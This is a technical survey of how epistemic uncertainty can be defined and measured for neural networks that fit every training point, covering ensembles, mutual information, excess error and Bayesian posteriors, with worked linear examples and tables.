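# Epistemic uncertainty in neural networks that fit every training point, and what misspecification means for them

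## Networks that fit every training point

Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, so more data could in principle reduce it, whereas aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the outcome itself, which more data of the same kind cannot remove. A commuter who has just moved to a new town has both. On her first morning she does not know whether the bus to work takes fifteen minutes or forty. After a month she knows it takes about twenty-five, and most of her epistemic uncertainty is gone, but traffic still shifts her arrival by a few minutes, and more rides will not change that. If she then takes the same bus on a Sunday for the first time, some of the epistemic uncertainty returns.

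Users of a neural network want to know which of its predictions on new inputs rest on little data. A large network can fit every training example exactly, in which case its training errors are all zero and can't help identify those predictions. Researchers disagree about whether such a network can still represent its lack of data, and about where that information would come from.

### Training and exact fit

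A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It applies layers of simple operations to an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, to produce an output. The output is a number in regression and a score for each possible label in classification. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one.

Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the known answers. For regression, the usual loss is the squared error, averaged over the training set. For classification, it is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label. With two classes, this is the logistic loss. Gradient descent starts from some initial weights, usually random, and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction in which the loss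 falls fastest. Each step replaces w with w − η∇L(w), where L is the loss and η is the step size. Stochastic gradient descent uses a small random batch of examples for each step.

A network is overparameterised if it has enough adjustable parameters to fit the whole training set exactly. Such a fit is called interpolation, and it means zero error in regression and every label correct in classification. With finite weights, squared error can reach zero but cross-entropy cannot, because the predicted probability of the correct label always stays below one.

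Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* how easily real networks can fit every training point. They trained an image classifier with about 1.65 million weights on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. Without any of the usual safeguards against overfitting, it labelled every training image correctly and about 86% of the test images. They then replaced the training labels with random ones and trained again. The network fitted all of those too, in only slightly more time, but its test accuracy fell to chance. Training error was zero in both runs, so it could not show whether a network had learned anything useful about images. They also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labelling of n examples, each described by d numbers.

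Not every modern network fits every training point. Wilson (2025) points out in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that many large language models are not overparameterised.

### Why training settles on one function

A model can fit every training point exactly and still have undetermined weights. For example, a linear model with three weights predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ for the input (x₁, x₂, x₃). If it is trained on the input (1, 0, 1) with answer 4 and the input (0, 1, 1) with answer 5, an exact fit requires w₁ + w₃ = 4 and w₂ + w₃ = 5. Two equations cannot determine three unknowns, and weights of the form (4 − t, 5 − t, t) satisfy both equations for any number t.

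An unseen input is any input that is not in the training set, whether or not it resembles the training data. At the unseen input (0, 0, 1), the prediction is t itself, so an exact fit can predict 3, −50 or a million. At (1, 1, 2), which is also unseen, every exact fit predicts 9 because this input is the sum of the two observed ones.

Gradient descent nevertheless returns a single answer in this two-point example. Each step on the squared error adds multiples of the observed inputs to the weights, so weights that start at zero always have the form a(1, 0, 1) + b(0, 1, 1). The only such combination that fits has a = 1 and b = 2, which gives the weights (1, 2, 3). This is also the least-norm solution, the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. That sum is (4 − t)² + (5 − t)² + t², which has its minimum, 14, at t = 3. Zhang and colleagues give the same argument for linear regression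 in general. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) explains that training from any other starting point ends at the exact fit closest to that point. The choice of t = 3 comes from the algorithm and its starting point, not from the two observations. Researchers call such a preference implicit bias.

Nonlinear networks can also fit the training data equally well with different weights. In *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, Fisher and Marzouk (2025) constructed many settings of a two-layer network's inner weights, all with identical training error, and found that they could give clearly different predictions at a new input.

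In classification, a training set is linearly separable if some linear score is positive for every example of one class and negative for every example of the other. The margin of such a score is the distance from the boundary, where the score is zero, to the nearest training example. Usually infinitely many boundaries separate the classes, and the largest-margin solution is the one whose boundary is farthest from its nearest training examples.

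Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent on the logistic loss moves towards the largest-margin solution, although the loss contains no term for the margin. Once every example is on the correct side, the loss on each shrinks exponentially with its score, so the examples nearest the boundary come to dominate the gradient, which moves the boundary away from them. Unlike in linear regression, the starting point does not affect the final direction. Convergence is extremely slow, with the remaining gap shrinking roughly in proportion to 1/log t after t steps. The result also depends on the algorithm. Adam, a popular method that adapts its step size for each weight, did not reach the largest-margin solution in their test.

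The theory is weaker for deep networks. Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks*, extended it to networks with residual connections (shortcuts that carry a signal past a layer). Their result requires that the outputs grow roughly as a fixed power of the weights and that the training loss is already small enough. Even then, training reaches a point that meets the necessary conditions for a largest margin, but Vardi cautions that such a point need not have the largest margin, even among nearby solutions.

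### Exact fit and good prediction

Statistics textbooks long warned that a model with zero training error would usually predict badly, because it had fitted the noise as well as the pattern. In 2019 Belkin and colleagues drew wide attention to a curve that complicates this advice. As a model gains parameters, its error on new data first falls, then rises to a peak near the point where it can just fit the training set, and then falls again. Wilson traces this "double descent" back to work by Opper and colleagues in 1989. Benign overfitting is the related finding that a model can fit noisy data exactly and still predict well. The review *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) distinguishes it from tempered overfitting, in which the exact fit does some harm, and catastrophic overfitting, which occurs at the peak of the curve. Wilson finds none of this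 mysterious, since linear models behave the same way and established theory covers any flexible model with a preference for simple solutions. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, agree that a model can fit its data exactly and predict well. But they reply to explanations of this type that what counts as a simple function depends on how one chooses to describe it, and that no theorem ties the simplicity of an individual function to success on new data. The guarantees that Wilson relies on do hold for any preference fixed before the data arrive, but they are strong only if training finds a well-fitting function that the preference favours.

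Good prediction in this sense means accuracy averaged over many new inputs of the same kind as the training data. A user cannot tell from that average which individual predictions to trust.

### Confidence after the data are separated

A classifier attaches a probability to each prediction, but training can push that probability towards one even where data are scarce. In the two-point example, we can replace the answers with labels, "plus" for (1, 0, 1) and "minus" for (0, 1, 1). The largest-margin direction is then (1, −1, 0), which gives the scores +1 and −1. Multiplying these weights by a positive number k leaves the boundary unchanged, but the probability of the correct label on each training example becomes 1/(1 + e⁻ᵏ), which rises towards one as k grows. The loss therefore keeps falling, and no finite k minimises it.

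The weights (−1, −3, 2) also give the scores +1 and −1 on the two training examples. They have the same loss at every k, yet they put the unseen input (1, 0, 0) in the opposite class.

| Scale k | Training loss, either classifier | Probability of "plus" at (1, 0, 0), weights k(1, −1, 0) | Probability of "plus" at (1, 0, 0), weights k(−1, −3, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
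| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 |

At k = 10 both classifiers are almost certain about (1, 0, 0), but they predict different classes. Someone who had only one of them would see no sign of the disagreement.

The same growth appears in real networks. When Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 passes through the data, the norm of its last layer's weights roughly doubled between pass 50 and the end, and the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003. On held-out images, the error rate also fell, from 12.4% to 8.9%, but the loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 because the network was much more confident in its remaining mistakes.

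Whether this counts as a defect depends on calibration. A classifier is calibrated if, among the predictions it makes with 80% confidence, about 80% are right. Growing confidence does not by itself make calibration worse, as *No Free Efficiency* (2026) notes about its own analysis. The harm comes when confidence rises without a matching gain in correctness, which can happen when labels are noisy. In *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) studied a setting in which even the best possible classifier makes errors, but the model has enough weights to separate the training set. They proved that gradient descent run to convergence has unbounded loss on new data and a calibration error that does not vanish, but that if it stops at the right moment, it becomes calibrated as the data grow. The stopping time in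 their proof depends on the true weights, which are unknown in practice, so the theorem shows that a good stopping point exists but not how to find it.

Checking calibration on the training set does not help either. Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, followed small networks through training with several optimisers. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, its accuracy on them is one and its confidence approaches one, so its measured calibration error there goes to zero. The networks could remain overconfident on test images, most severely with the Muon optimiser, which produced unusually large training margins.

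### Several networks instead of one

One exact fit cannot show how arbitrary it is, so an obvious remedy is to compare several. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks, each trained on the full training set from a different random starting point and in its own random order. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed it as a way to estimate uncertainty in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, and recommended five networks by default. They also tried bagging, an older technique that trains each network on a random resample of the data, and found that it made the results worse. A resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and networks usually benefit from having more.

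The ensemble's spread at a given input is how much its members' predictions differ there. In the regression version of the two-point example, three members could start with weights (0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 3) and (3, 0, 0). Gradient descent moves each member to the exact fit nearest its starting weights, which gives (1, 2, 3), (0, 1, 4) and (2, 3, 2). All three reproduce both observations and predict 9 at (1, 1, 2), but at (0, 0, 1) they predict 3, 4 and 2.

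The members' disagreement looks like epistemic uncertainty. Traditionally, it is read that way because all members should converge on the same prediction with unlimited data, so disagreement should mark places where data are short. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2025), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, describe this reasoning and dispute it for overparameterised models. In the small example, starting weights ten times as large would have made the spread at (0, 0, 1) ten times as wide, with the same two observations. The observations determine where the members can differ, but the scale of the starting weights, chosen before training, determines by how much. Training error would be zero in either case, so information about unseen inputs would have to come from something else.

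## What counts as epistemic uncertainty

Researchers use the term "epistemic uncertainty" for different quantities. Some measure how much several models disagree about an outcome, others measure how far a prediction falls short of the best possible one, and a few measure how much the weights could still vary. When a network fits every training point, one of these quantities can be zero while another is large.

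The border between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty depends on the model and its inputs, so any measurement of either holds only for that model and those inputs. The commuter's traffic delays are aleatoric as long as she predicts her arrival from the departure time alone. If she also considers weather and roadworks, she can predict some of those delays, but she needs many more rides to learn how. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) explain in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that extra inputs tend to reduce aleatoric uncertainty and increase epistemic uncertainty, because the model becomes harder to fit and needs more data.

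### Mutual information

The usual measure in classification builds on entropy, which expresses in bits how unpredictable a label is. With two labels of probability p and 1 − p, the entropy is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

It equals 1 bit at p = 0.5 and zero when one label is certain.

The calculation starts from several classifiers. They may be the members of a deep ensemble or samples from a posterior, the probability distribution over parameters that results from combining a prior (a distribution chosen before training) with the data. The entropy of their averaged prediction is the total uncertainty. The average of their separate entropies counts as aleatoric, because it would remain even if we knew which classifier was right. The rest counts as epistemic:

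epistemic = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction).

This difference is the mutual information between the label and the parameters, which is the average amount by which knowing the parameters would reduce uncertainty about the label.

Suppose one classifier gives "plus" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1. Their average is 0.5, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each classifier's own entropy is 0.469 bits, which leaves 0.531 bits of epistemic uncertainty. If both classifiers predict 0.5 instead, the total is still 1 bit, but each classifier's own entropy is also 1 bit, so the epistemic uncertainty is zero. Someone who saw only the averaged prediction could not tell the two cases apart.

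Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, object that mutual information measures conflict between models rather than ignorance. Someone who has seen no data might consider every chance of "plus" between 0 and 1 equally likely. The total uncertainty is then 1 bit, but when measured by mutual information, only 0.28 bits of it are epistemic and the other 0.72 are noise. Mutual information reaches its maximum of 1 bit when someone is sure that the chance is either exactly 0 or exactly 1 but doesn't know which. That person knows more than the first, because she knows that the outcome involves no randomness.

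The same problem appeared in their experiments with ensembles of ten networks. Networks trained on a small fraction of the images classified poorly, yet the measured epistemic uncertainty was low. It also stayed low when they shrank the images to three by three pixels, although accuracy fell sharply. A different method, which approximates a posterior around a single trained network, behaved more as they expected on handwritten digits, so part of the problem may lie in how one obtains the set of models.

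With separable data, mutual information can also change while the data stay the same. In the two-point example, two classifiers disagree about (1, 0, 0). The mutual information at that point is 0.16 bits when the scale k of their weights is 1, 0.94 bits at k = 5 and almost exactly 1 bit at k = 10. But gradient descent on the logistic loss would eventually turn both classifiers towards the largest-margin direction, which would remove the disagreement and lower the mutual information again.

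### Variance of the predictions

In regression, researchers usually measure the variance of the predictions. If θ stands for the parameters, the law of total variance splits the variance of the outcome y at an input x into two terms:

Var(y | x) = E[Var(y | x, θ)] + Var(E[y | x, θ]).

The aleatoric term, E[Var(y | x, θ)], is the average noise variance that the models predict. The epistemic term, Var(E[y | x, θ]), is the variance of their mean predictions. In the two-point example, the three ensemble members predict 3, 4 and 2 at (0, 0, 1), so the epistemic variance there is 2/3. It is zero at (1, 1, 2), where all members agree. The aleatoric term requires an estimate of the noise, which can't be obtained from the training errors because they are all zero.

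The task's loss function can determine whether to measure uncertainty by entropy or variance. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) defines uncertainty as the loss one expects from the best available action, judged by one's own beliefs. If the task is to guess a number under squared error, the best guess is the mean and the expected loss is the variance. If the task is to state probabilities under logarithmic loss, the expected loss is the entropy. The reducible part of the uncertainty is how much this expected loss would fall, on average, after unlimited further data.

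That definition requires specifying which data to collect, because the choice determines how much more data would reduce the uncertainty. In the two-point example, a thousand more observations at (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) would leave the prediction at (0, 0, 1) as uncertain as before, whereas one noise-free observation at (0, 0, 1) would remove the uncertainty there completely.

Mutual information only estimates this reduction, and it relies on the current model to simulate the future data. Bickford Smith and colleagues tested it on simple models whose posteriors they could calculate exactly and which were certain to recover the truth with unlimited data. With few observations, the estimate could be far from the actual reduction, but the error shrank as the data grew. Mutual information still worked better than total entropy for choosing which example to label next. They suggest this is because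 it tracks how much the next observation will reveal about the parameters, which is a more modest target than the long-run fall in predictive uncertainty.

### Excess error over the best possible predictor

Spread among models can only be a sign of error. One could instead define epistemic uncertainty as the avoidable error itself, as Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021) do in *DEUP*. Let R(f, x) be the expected loss of a predictor f at the input x, and let A(x) be the lowest expected loss that any predictor could achieve there. The excess error is

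ER(f, x) = R(f, x) − A(x).

With squared loss, A(x) is the variance of the noise and the excess error is (f(x) − μ(x))², where μ(x) is the true average outcome. With logarithmic loss, A(x) is the entropy of the true label probabilities and the excess error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true probabilities to the predicted ones.

Models can agree perfectly and still have a large excess error. Every linear model that fits the two-point example predicts 9 at (1, 1, 2). If the true relationship is not linear and the average outcome there is 12, the excess squared error is 9, even though the spread of predictions is zero. The reverse can also happen, as with the two pairs of classifiers if we assume a true probability of "plus".

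| Predictions for "plus" | True probability | Mutual information (bits) | Variance of predictions | Excess error of the average (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.531 | 0.16 | 0.531 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.531 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.531 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The match between mutual information and excess error in the top row is an instance of a general result. If one of the two classifiers is right, the averaged prediction of 0.5 has an average loss of 1 bit, and the best predictor would have an average loss of 0.469 bits. Xu and Raginsky (2020) proved the general result in *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning*. They assume that the true parameters are drawn from the prior and the data are then drawn from the model with those parameters. Under logarithmic loss, the smallest average excess error that any method can achieve over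 such draws equals the mutual information between the label and the parameters given the data. For models with a fixed number of parameters, they also derived bounds that shrink to zero as the data grow. In the rows where the two measures differ, the assumption fails because neither classifier has the true probability.

Excess error is closer to what a user wants to know, but nobody can calculate it without knowing the true probabilities. A common workaround is to let the ensemble stand in for the truth, and the answer then depends on how one does so. *From Risk to Uncertainty* (2024) compares estimates that replace the truth and the prediction either with a randomly drawn model or with the average of all models. For the predictions 0.9 and 0.1 under logarithmic loss, these choices give the following values:

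| Stand-in for the truth | Prediction under test | Estimated excess error (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Average | 0 |
| Random model | Average | 0.531 |
| Average | Random model | 0.737 |
| Random model | Random model | 1.268 |

The estimate that uses the average on both sides is zero for every ensemble, because it compares a prediction with itself. All four estimates are zero when the models agree, whatever the truth is. Lahlou and colleagues avoid the substitution by training a second model to predict the first model's errors.

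### Uncertainty about the weights

Some researchers use "epistemic uncertainty" to mean uncertainty about the parameters. In a linear model with enough varied data, uncertainty about the weights and uncertainty about the predictions disappear together. In a neural network, uncertainty about the weights can remain after uncertainty about the predictions has disappeared, because different weights can produce exactly the same function.

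*On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, 2026) studies networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. Each neuron multiplies the inputs by its incoming weights, adds the products, replaces a negative sum with zero, and multiplies the result by its outgoing weight. The network's output is the sum over all neurons. Reordering the neurons changes the list of weights but not the output, so a network with M distinct neurons has M! equivalent orderings.

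Splitting a neuron has a similar effect. With a single input x, a neuron whose incoming and outgoing weights are both 2 computes 4·max(0, x). Two neurons can compute the same function if both weights are 1.2 in one and 1.6 in the other, because their outputs, 1.44·max(0, x) and 2.56·max(0, x), add up to 4·max(0, x). The squared weights sum to 8 in both networks, so the usual penalty on large weights is the same for both. More generally, one neuron can contribute any fraction c of the output and the other 1 − c, with weights 2√c and 2√(1 − c).

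Rügamer derives the posterior distribution of such shares when the prior on the weights is Gaussian. In this example, c is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, however much data the network is trained on, while the variance of the predictions goes to zero as the amount of data grows without limit. He confirmed the pattern in simulations where the true function needed five hidden neurons and the sample size ranged from 64 to 16,384. In networks with exactly five neurons, predictions converged to the true function while the variance of the weights stayed roughly constant. In wider networks, the measured shares closely followed the distribution he had derived.

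These results assume that the network can represent the true function and that the data eventually rule out every other function. In the two-point example, by contrast, changing the undetermined weights changes the prediction at (0, 0, 1). The number of undetermined weights therefore does not measure how much is still unknown about the function at unseen inputs.

Rügamer defends counting weight uncertainty on the grounds that some procedures use the weights directly. The obvious objection is that a decision depends only on predictions. A doctor who uses a network to read a scan gains nothing from knowing which of two neurons performs a computation. Rügamer concedes that working with functions instead of weights largely removes the problem. But continual learning, in which a network learns a new task without forgetting an earlier one, often relies on the weights. A common method estimates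 how important each weight was for the earlier task and penalises changes to the important ones. In his test with 20 neurons where five would be enough, redundant neurons inflated these estimates about sevenfold, and correcting for them lowered the error on the new task. A standard check on whether posterior sampling has converged can also keep signalling failure after the predictions have settled, because separate runs have reached different but equivalent weights. He also mentions model compression and interpretability, the study of what a network's parts do.

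This reply shows that weight uncertainty has practical consequences, but not that it is a kind of ignorance about the outcome. Both of his demonstrations solve the problem by subtracting the variation that leaves the function unchanged. Only the variation that changes the function matters to a user who wants to know how far to trust a prediction.

### Variation from the data and from the random seed

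The measures above do not separate two reasons predictions can vary. A different training sample would have given a different network, and so would a different random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. Huang, Lam and Zhang (2023) call the first data variability and the second procedural variability in *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks*.

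The two-point example allows an exact calculation. Let the observed answers be y₁ and y₂ and the starting weights (a, b, c). Gradient descent ends at the exact fit nearest the start, so it minimises (y₁ − t − a)² + (y₂ − t − b)² + (t − c)². The solution is

t = (y₁ + y₂)/3 + (c − a − b)/3.

The part (y₁ + y₂)/3 comes from the data and the part (c − a − b)/3 from the seed. Suppose the noise in each answer has variance σ², each starting weight has variance s², and the noise terms and starting weights are all independent. If we keep the two inputs fixed, the variances are as follows.

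| Input | Prediction | Variance from the data | Variance from the seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1), observed | y₁ | σ² | 0 |
| (1, 1, 2), unseen | y₁ + y₂ | 2σ² | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1), unseen | (y₁ + y₂ + c − a − b)/3 | 2σ²/9 | s²/3 |

A deep ensemble trains all its members on the same data, so the spread of their predictions reflects only the variance from the seed. *Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) makes this point about deep ensembles in general and adds that the spread also leaves out bias, the error all the models share. At (1, 1, 2) the ensemble's spread is zero even if the two answers are very noisy.

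Huang and colleagues proved that, for very wide networks, averaging m networks divides the seed's contribution to the variance of the prediction by m and leaves the data's contribution unchanged. In an earlier draft, *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2021), they recommended improving the training if the seed contributes more to the variance and collecting more data if the data does.

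That advice can mislead when the fit is exact. If the starting weights are zero on average, averaging thousands of networks in the two-point example would give a prediction very close to 3 at (0, 0, 1). The result would be reproducible, but the observations would fit any other value there equally well. Averaging removes the variation from the seed without adding any information about that input. Only an observation that depends on t can provide that information.

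### Tests for a measure

Wimmer and colleagues require a measure of epistemic uncertainty to be zero when we know the true probabilities and largest when we know nothing. For a network that fits every training point, these requirements suggest tests at three kinds of input.

Epistemic uncertainty at a training point should be zero if the observed answer contains no noise, because one observation is then enough to determine the correct answer. If the answer is noisy, some uncertainty about the average answer should remain after one observation and shrink as observations of the same input accumulate. The spread of an exactly fitting regression ensemble is zero in both cases. For example, if the answer 4 at (1, 0, 1) includes noise of 0.5, the true average is 3.5, but every member predicts 4 and so has an excess squared error of 0.25 there.

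Between training points, the measure should rise wherever the true function could still bend. The input (0.5, 0.5, 1) lies halfway between the two observed ones, and every exact linear fit predicts 4.5 there, so the spread is zero. That is correct if the relationship is linear and the answers are free of noise, but not if the relationship curves. Lahlou and colleagues show such a failure with a Gaussian process, a model that gives each prediction a standard deviation. They fitted it to points between 0 and 0.5 and between 1.5 and 2. In the gap, the true function ran well outside the band that the standard deviation implied. After they added five points and refitted the model, the standard deviation was almost zero everywhere. A measure can therefore rise in a gap and still be much too small, and we can detect this only by comparing it with actual errors.

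Uncertainty should return to its pre-training level far from all the data, but distance alone does not ensure this. The three-member ensemble predicts 30, 40 and 20 at (0, 0, 10), but at (10, 10, 20), which is farther away, all members predict 90. In the classification version, both separating classifiers give (10, −10, 0) a score of 20 at k = 1 and assign almost all the probability to "plus", so mutual information and total entropy are close to zero there. That confidence is justified only if the linear boundary still holds so far from the two training examples, which those examples cannot establish.

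## How a perfect fit can leave uncertainty elsewhere

An exact fit determines a network's outputs at the training inputs but usually not at other inputs. Bayesian inference is one way to measure the remaining uncertainty. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the functions the model can represent, and rules out every function that disagrees with the observations. At inputs where the remaining functions give different predictions, the posterior variance is positive, even though each of these functions has zero training error.

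### Two observations and one free weight

The two-point example is easier to solve with simpler inputs. Suppose the observed answers are 1 at (1, 0, 0) and 2 at (0, 1, 0). An exact fit requires w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2. The third weight, t, can take any value because both inputs have a zero in the third place, so every exact fit has the form (1, 2, t).

Suppose the prior gives each weight an independent standard normal distribution, N(0, 1). If the answers contain no noise, only weight vectors with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2 fit both answers exactly. Because the weights are independent under the prior, fixing w₁ and w₂ leaves the posterior of the third weight, t, at N(0, 1).

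The prediction at an input (x₁, x₂, x₃) is x₁ + 2x₂ + tx₃. Its mean is x₁ + 2x₂ and its variance is x₃².

| Input | Prior variance | Posterior mean | Posterior variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0), observed | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1, 0), observed | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.8, 0), unseen | 1 | 2.2 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0, 0.8), unseen | 1 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| (0, 0, 1), unseen | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The two observations remove all the variance at (0.6, 0.8, 0), which is a combination of the observed inputs. They remove 36% of the variance at (0.6, 0, 0.8) and none at (0, 0, 1).

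The same thing happens in any model that is linear in its weights, as Miani (2026) shows in the doctoral thesis *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong*. If the prior has the same variance in every direction, the posterior keeps that variance along each weight direction that leaves the training outputs unchanged. His example is a line with unknown slope and intercept and a single observation at x = 1/3. With standard normal priors on both, the posterior variance of the line's height at x is (3x − 1)²/10. This is zero at the observation, 0.4 at x = 1 and 6.4 at x = 3, so here the uncertainty does grow with distance from the data.

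### Posterior samples from gradient descent

Ordinary training can draw samples from this posterior. Suppose gradient descent on half the summed squared error starts from the weights (a, b, c). The gradient is (w₁ − 1, w₂ − 2, 0). With a step size of 0.1, each step shrinks the errors in the first two weights by a tenth and leaves the third weight unchanged, so training converges to (1, 2, c). If the starting weights come from the prior, c follows N(0, 1), which is also the posterior distribution of t. Each new random start therefore gives an exact, independent sample from the posterior.

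Matthews and colleagues proved in 2017 that, in overparameterised linear regression without noise, drawing initial weights from the prior and training them to convergence by gradient descent gives a sample from the posterior. The spread of an ensemble trained this way therefore estimates the posterior variance. *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection* (2020) uses the 2017 result to compare models.

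The equivalence depends on the prior. Suppose w₂ and t have a correlation of 0.5 under the prior. Learning that w₂ = 2 should then change the distribution of t to N(1, 0.75), but gradient descent doesn't change t, so its distribution stays at N(0, 1). The samples are correct in the original example because the prior has the same variance in every direction and no correlations.

In nonlinear models, the gradient's direction depends on the current weights, so the proof no longer applies. Something similar may still hold in some nonlinear models. *Bilinear Sequence Regression* (2024) studies a model whose predictions depend on the product of two weight matrices. Without noise, the best possible estimate averages over all the exact fits. After comparing many training runs, the researchers speculated that gradient descent from random starts approximately samples these fits, and they built an estimator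 that averages the runs.

### Gaussian processes with noiseless data

The calculation also works for functions that are nonlinear in the input. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. It is defined by a mean function m(x) and a kernel k(x, x′), which is the prior covariance between the function's values at x and x′. The linear model with standard normal weights is a Gaussian process with mean zero and kernel x₁x₁′ + x₂x₂′ + x₃x₃′.

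Let X be the training inputs and y their answers. If the answers contain no noise, the posterior at an input x has

mean = m(x) + k(x, X)K⁻¹(y − m(X)),

variance = k(x, x) − k(x, X)K⁻¹k(X, x).

The term k(x, x) is the prior variance at x. The row k(x, X) lists the covariances between the function's value at x and its values at the training inputs, and k(X, x) is the same list written as a column. The matrix K contains the covariances among the function's values at the training inputs. Its inverse corrects for overlap between observations, so that two nearly identical ones do not count twice. The product of the row, the inverse and the column is the variance that the observations remove.

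At a training input, k(x, X) is a row of K. Multiplying it by K⁻¹ gives a list with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, which picks out k(x, x) from the column k(X, x). The two terms in the variance then cancel, leaving zero.

The formula also applies to the earlier version of the two-point example, with inputs (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). There K has 2 on its diagonal and 1 elsewhere, and at (0, 0, 1) both covariances are 1. The product is 2/3, which leaves a variance of 1/3. This equals the random-seed variance calculated earlier, s²/3, when s², the variance of the starting weights, is 1.

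A common kernel for curved functions is exp(−(x − x′)²/(2ℓ²)), where the length scale ℓ sets how far apart two inputs can be before their values become nearly unrelated. The table shows the posterior variance after noiseless observations at x = 0 and x = 2.

| Input x | Variance with ℓ = 1 | Variance with ℓ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, observed | 0 | 0 |
| 1, unseen | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| 2, observed | 0 | 0 |
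| 3, unseen | 0.63 | 0.15 |
| 4, unseen | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| 10, unseen | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With either length scale, the variance is zero at the observations, rises between them and returns to its prior value far away. But at x = 1 it is more than ten times as large with ℓ = 1 as with ℓ = 2, although the data are the same.

The answers y affect the mean but not the variance. If the second answer in the two-point example were 200 instead of 2, the variance at (0, 0, 1) would still be 1. An answer of 200 is almost impossible under a prior with variance 1, so it should cast doubt on the prior, but the variance cannot reflect that doubt when the kernel is fixed. *Epistemic Uncertainty and Observation Noise with the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Calvo-Ordoñez, Palla and Ciosek, 2024) uses the variance's independence from the answers to estimate it by training a few extra networks on artificial answers computed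 from the training inputs alone. On a one-dimensional test problem, five such networks closely reproduced the exact result.

The prior also determines the size of the variance. Multiplying the kernel by 100 multiplies the variance by 100 everywhere. If the prior mean is zero, this leaves the predicted mean unchanged, so neither the fit nor the predicted mean indicates the right scale.

One can estimate the scale by choosing the prior variance that makes the observed answers most probable. For the answers 1 and 2, this is (1² + 2²)/2 = 2.5, and for 1 and 200 it is about 20,000. The answers then do influence the uncertainty. But the estimate comes entirely from w₁ and w₂, and we apply it to t only because we assume that all three weights have the same prior variance, which neither observation can test.

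### Posteriors of neural networks

A network with random weights is a random function, so a prior over weights implies a prior over functions. As all the layers become very wide, this prior approaches a Gaussian process. Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020) proved in *Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks* that the exact posterior also converges to the Gaussian process posterior. The Gaussian process formulas therefore describe the result of exact Bayesian inference for very wide networks.

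In this limit the kernel is normally fixed, so the variance does not depend on the observed answers. But according to *Posterior Bayesian Neural Networks with Dependent Weights* (2025), if the prior makes the weights depend on one another, the kernel can remain random however wide the network becomes, and the posterior assigns more probability to kernels that fit the observed answers better.

Networks of ordinary width are harder to analyse, but Fisher and Marzouk found a case they could solve exactly. They restricted the inner weights of two-layer networks to 200,000 randomly drawn settings, each equally likely in advance, and gave the last layer's weights a normal prior. Once the inner weights are fixed, the network is a linear model, and its prediction at a new input has a normal distribution. The full posterior prediction is a mixture of these distributions, each weighted in proportion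 to the probability that its setting assigned to the training answers, so the answers can affect the overall variance. They assumed a small noise variance of 0.01, so the fits were close but not exact.

The number of inner-weight settings that mattered depended on the size of the problem. With ten-dimensional inputs, up to 98% of the settings received a weight above one in a million. With larger inputs and about as many last-layer weights as training examples, often only one setting did. When the last layer has many more weights than there are examples, it can fit the answers with almost any inner weights, so the data cannot narrow the settings down to one.

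Random draws might miss the best inner weights, so Fisher and Marzouk repeated the calculation with 1,000 of the equally well-fitting settings they had constructed. The predictions at a new input formed several separate peaks. A method that explores only one peak misses the differences between them. For example, if two equally likely settings predict 1 and −1, each with variance 0.1, the total variance is 1.1, but a method that explores only one of them gives 0.1.

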